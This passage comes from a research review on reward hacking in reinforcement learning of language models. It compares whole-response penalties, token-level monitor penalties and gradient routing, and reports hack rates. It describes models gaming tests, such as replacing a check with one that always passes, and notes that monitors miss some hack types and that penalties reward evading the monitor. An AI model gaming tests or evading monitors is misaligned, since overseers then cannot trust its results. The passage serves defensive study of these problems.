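Since $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 for positive $z$, the discount is mild only when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha = 1$, a response with an above-average score keeps up to half of its reward. At $\alpha = 2$, the value Wu and Tang chose, its reward becomes negative. That change of sign probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$.

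| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, honest solutions | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The figures are percentages of LeetCode test problems. Wu and Tang measured hacks when the models had access to the tests and honest solutions when they did not, so hacking could not inflate the rate of honest solutions. The method worked similarly well on two Qwen3 models, whose hack rates fell from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

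So a penalty can undo most of the hacking without locating the hack within the response. The penalty also seems to have little effect on legitimate work. In every group, some responses have above-average shortcut scores and lose their reward, even if no response in the group hacks. Yet when Wu and Tang applied the method in training without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini still solved 15.0% of problems, compared with 15.2% without the method. This fits the calculation for the sign-off above.

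### Flagging the hack's tokens

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 27 November 2026) is the study closest to a test of localized penalties. It describes a monitor that gives each token a hack score based on a model's internal activity, using a method called Representational Effective Theory (RET). The researchers trained the monitor on the activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, as it processed examples of hacking and honest coding written by another language model. GPT-OSS-20B hardly ever hacked at that point.

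They then tested the monitor on a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Given one hacking token and one ordinary token, the monitor scored the hacking token higher 99.5% of the time. It flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others. The labelled hack spans averaged about 270 tokens per hacked response, because they included both the code and the reasoning in which the model committed to the exploit.

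#### Training with the monitor

The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning from the original model, this time with rewards based on the monitor's scores. Apart from a small reward for format, each token gets

- −4 if the monitor flags it;
- +4 if the monitor does not flag it, the response passes the tests and the response as a whole is not flagged;
- 0 otherwise.

The last case matches the third treatment in the table of penalties, because a flagged response loses its reward for passing. The monitor labels the decision to hack as well as the hack itself, so the plan can also get a direct penalty.

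Sound work in a hacked response still gets a negative advantage after the baseline is subtracted. Suppose half of 16 responses pass honestly and half hack, with a tenth of the tokens in each hacked response flagged. The average reward per token is 4 for an honest response and −0.4 for a hacked one, so the baseline is 1.8. The advantage is +2.2 for tokens in honest responses, −5.8 for flagged tokens and −1.8 for the unflagged tokens around them. A whole-response penalty of −4 would have given every token in the hacked responses an advantage of −4, so penalizing only the flagged tokens reduces the pressure on the surrounding text by more than half.

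In three runs of 720 steps each, this training kept hacking near zero. On 1,061 new problems, the models passed the tests honestly more often than models trained without the monitor. Rewards based on a simple linear probe of the model's activity worked about as well. But localizing a penalty helps only if the labels are good. A third, cruder monitor also flagged ordinary text, and its training run collapsed by step 90 when the reward fell to zero.

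When the researchers instead added the monitor's score directly to the training loss, hacking eventually returned in all three runs that used the main version of the monitor. Both setups applied the penalty at similar places in the text, so how the penalty entered the update must have mattered.

The experiment can't show whether token-level penalties work better than whole-response ones, because it always used both together. A run that only withdrew the reward from flagged responses might have done just as well.

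### Localizing in the parameters

Even an update applied only to a hack token changes parameters the model also uses for other text. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, control where in the network the model stores what it learns from a hack. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to every layer of a frozen model. When a monitor flags a response, the update changes only one of them, the "forget" set. All other responses update both sets. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

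Under GRAFT, the monitor does not affect the reward, so a flagged hack earns as much as an unflagged one. A penalty for flagged hacks would create an incentive to hack in ways the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a game where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The model returned its solution and the code that tested it, so it could earn the reward in several dishonest ways. The monitor flagged every hack in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed all other kinds.

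Before the deletion, the GRAFT model committed the flagged kind of hack in up to 38% of responses. After the deletion, it hacked in any way in only 1.6% of responses, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also kept its new skill, solving 79.2% of problems in a version of the game where hacking was impossible, up from 60.2% before training. An ordinary reward penalty eliminated the flagged kind of hack, but the resulting model hacked in other ways in about 26% of responses. As a control, the researchers let every response update both sets of neurons and then deleted one set. That model hacked in about 22% of responses, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

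It is less clear why GRAFT also prevented the hacks that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues suggest that once the model can earn the reward with a flagged hack, other kinds of hack add little reward, so the model doesn't learn them. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version of GRAFT also worked when Qwen3-32B simply imitated a fixed set of agent transcripts, about half of which contained hacks. The researchers labelled a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it hacked on none of 99 tasks, whereas a model trained only on honest transcripts hacked on about 30%. This experiment used one run per method, and without such a prompt the differences between most methods were small.

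#### Two meanings of "localized"

MRTPO and the RET-based penalties localize credit in the text, while GRAFT localizes learning in the parameters, so their side effects differ. GRAFT's monitor flags whole responses, so the part of the model that researchers delete also contains what it learned from any sound work in those responses. But deletion also removes whatever the model learned from the text around the hack, which should include the effects of noise and shared parameters on a sign-off, and it may remove some of the trait hitchhiking that comes from flagged hacks.

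GRAFT can also fail if the model starts hacking on every response, because no honest solutions remain to learn from. Ward and colleagues saw this in a small sorting task, where a reward penalty did slightly better. Useful skills can also end up in the forget set, because unflagged responses update both sets. When half of the Countdown prompts made hacking impossible, a simpler method that changes the prompt during training did as well as GRAFT.

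One could combine the two approaches by sending only the gradients of flagged tokens to the forget set and letting the rest of the response update both sets as usual. This would be straightforward to calculate because the gradient is a sum over tokens. The risk is that an unflagged plan would stay in the permanent part of the model.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to label hack spans and compare whole-response, span and token credit with everything else fixed. In MA-RLHF, the gap between reward-model scores and GPT-4's ratings suggests that span length could matter, but the paper does not count exploits. MRTPO holds the advantages fixed but does not measure hacking. The RET experiments do, but they do not vary where the penalty is placed without changing anything else.

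Ustaomeroglu and Qu's coding environment and labels would make such a study feasible. One set of runs would keep the flawed reward and compare broadcasting with weights concentrated on the labelled hack spans. The weights would average 1, and a control would shuffle them among the tokens. Another set would penalize detected hacks, either across the whole response or only on the labelled span, with the same total penalty. For each run, researchers would record how many updates it takes before half of the responses contain hacks, how many honest solutions survive, and how often incidental text such as a confident sign-off appears after honest code. If the argument about accurate credit is right, concentrated weights should speed up hacking under the flawed reward, and shuffled weights should not.
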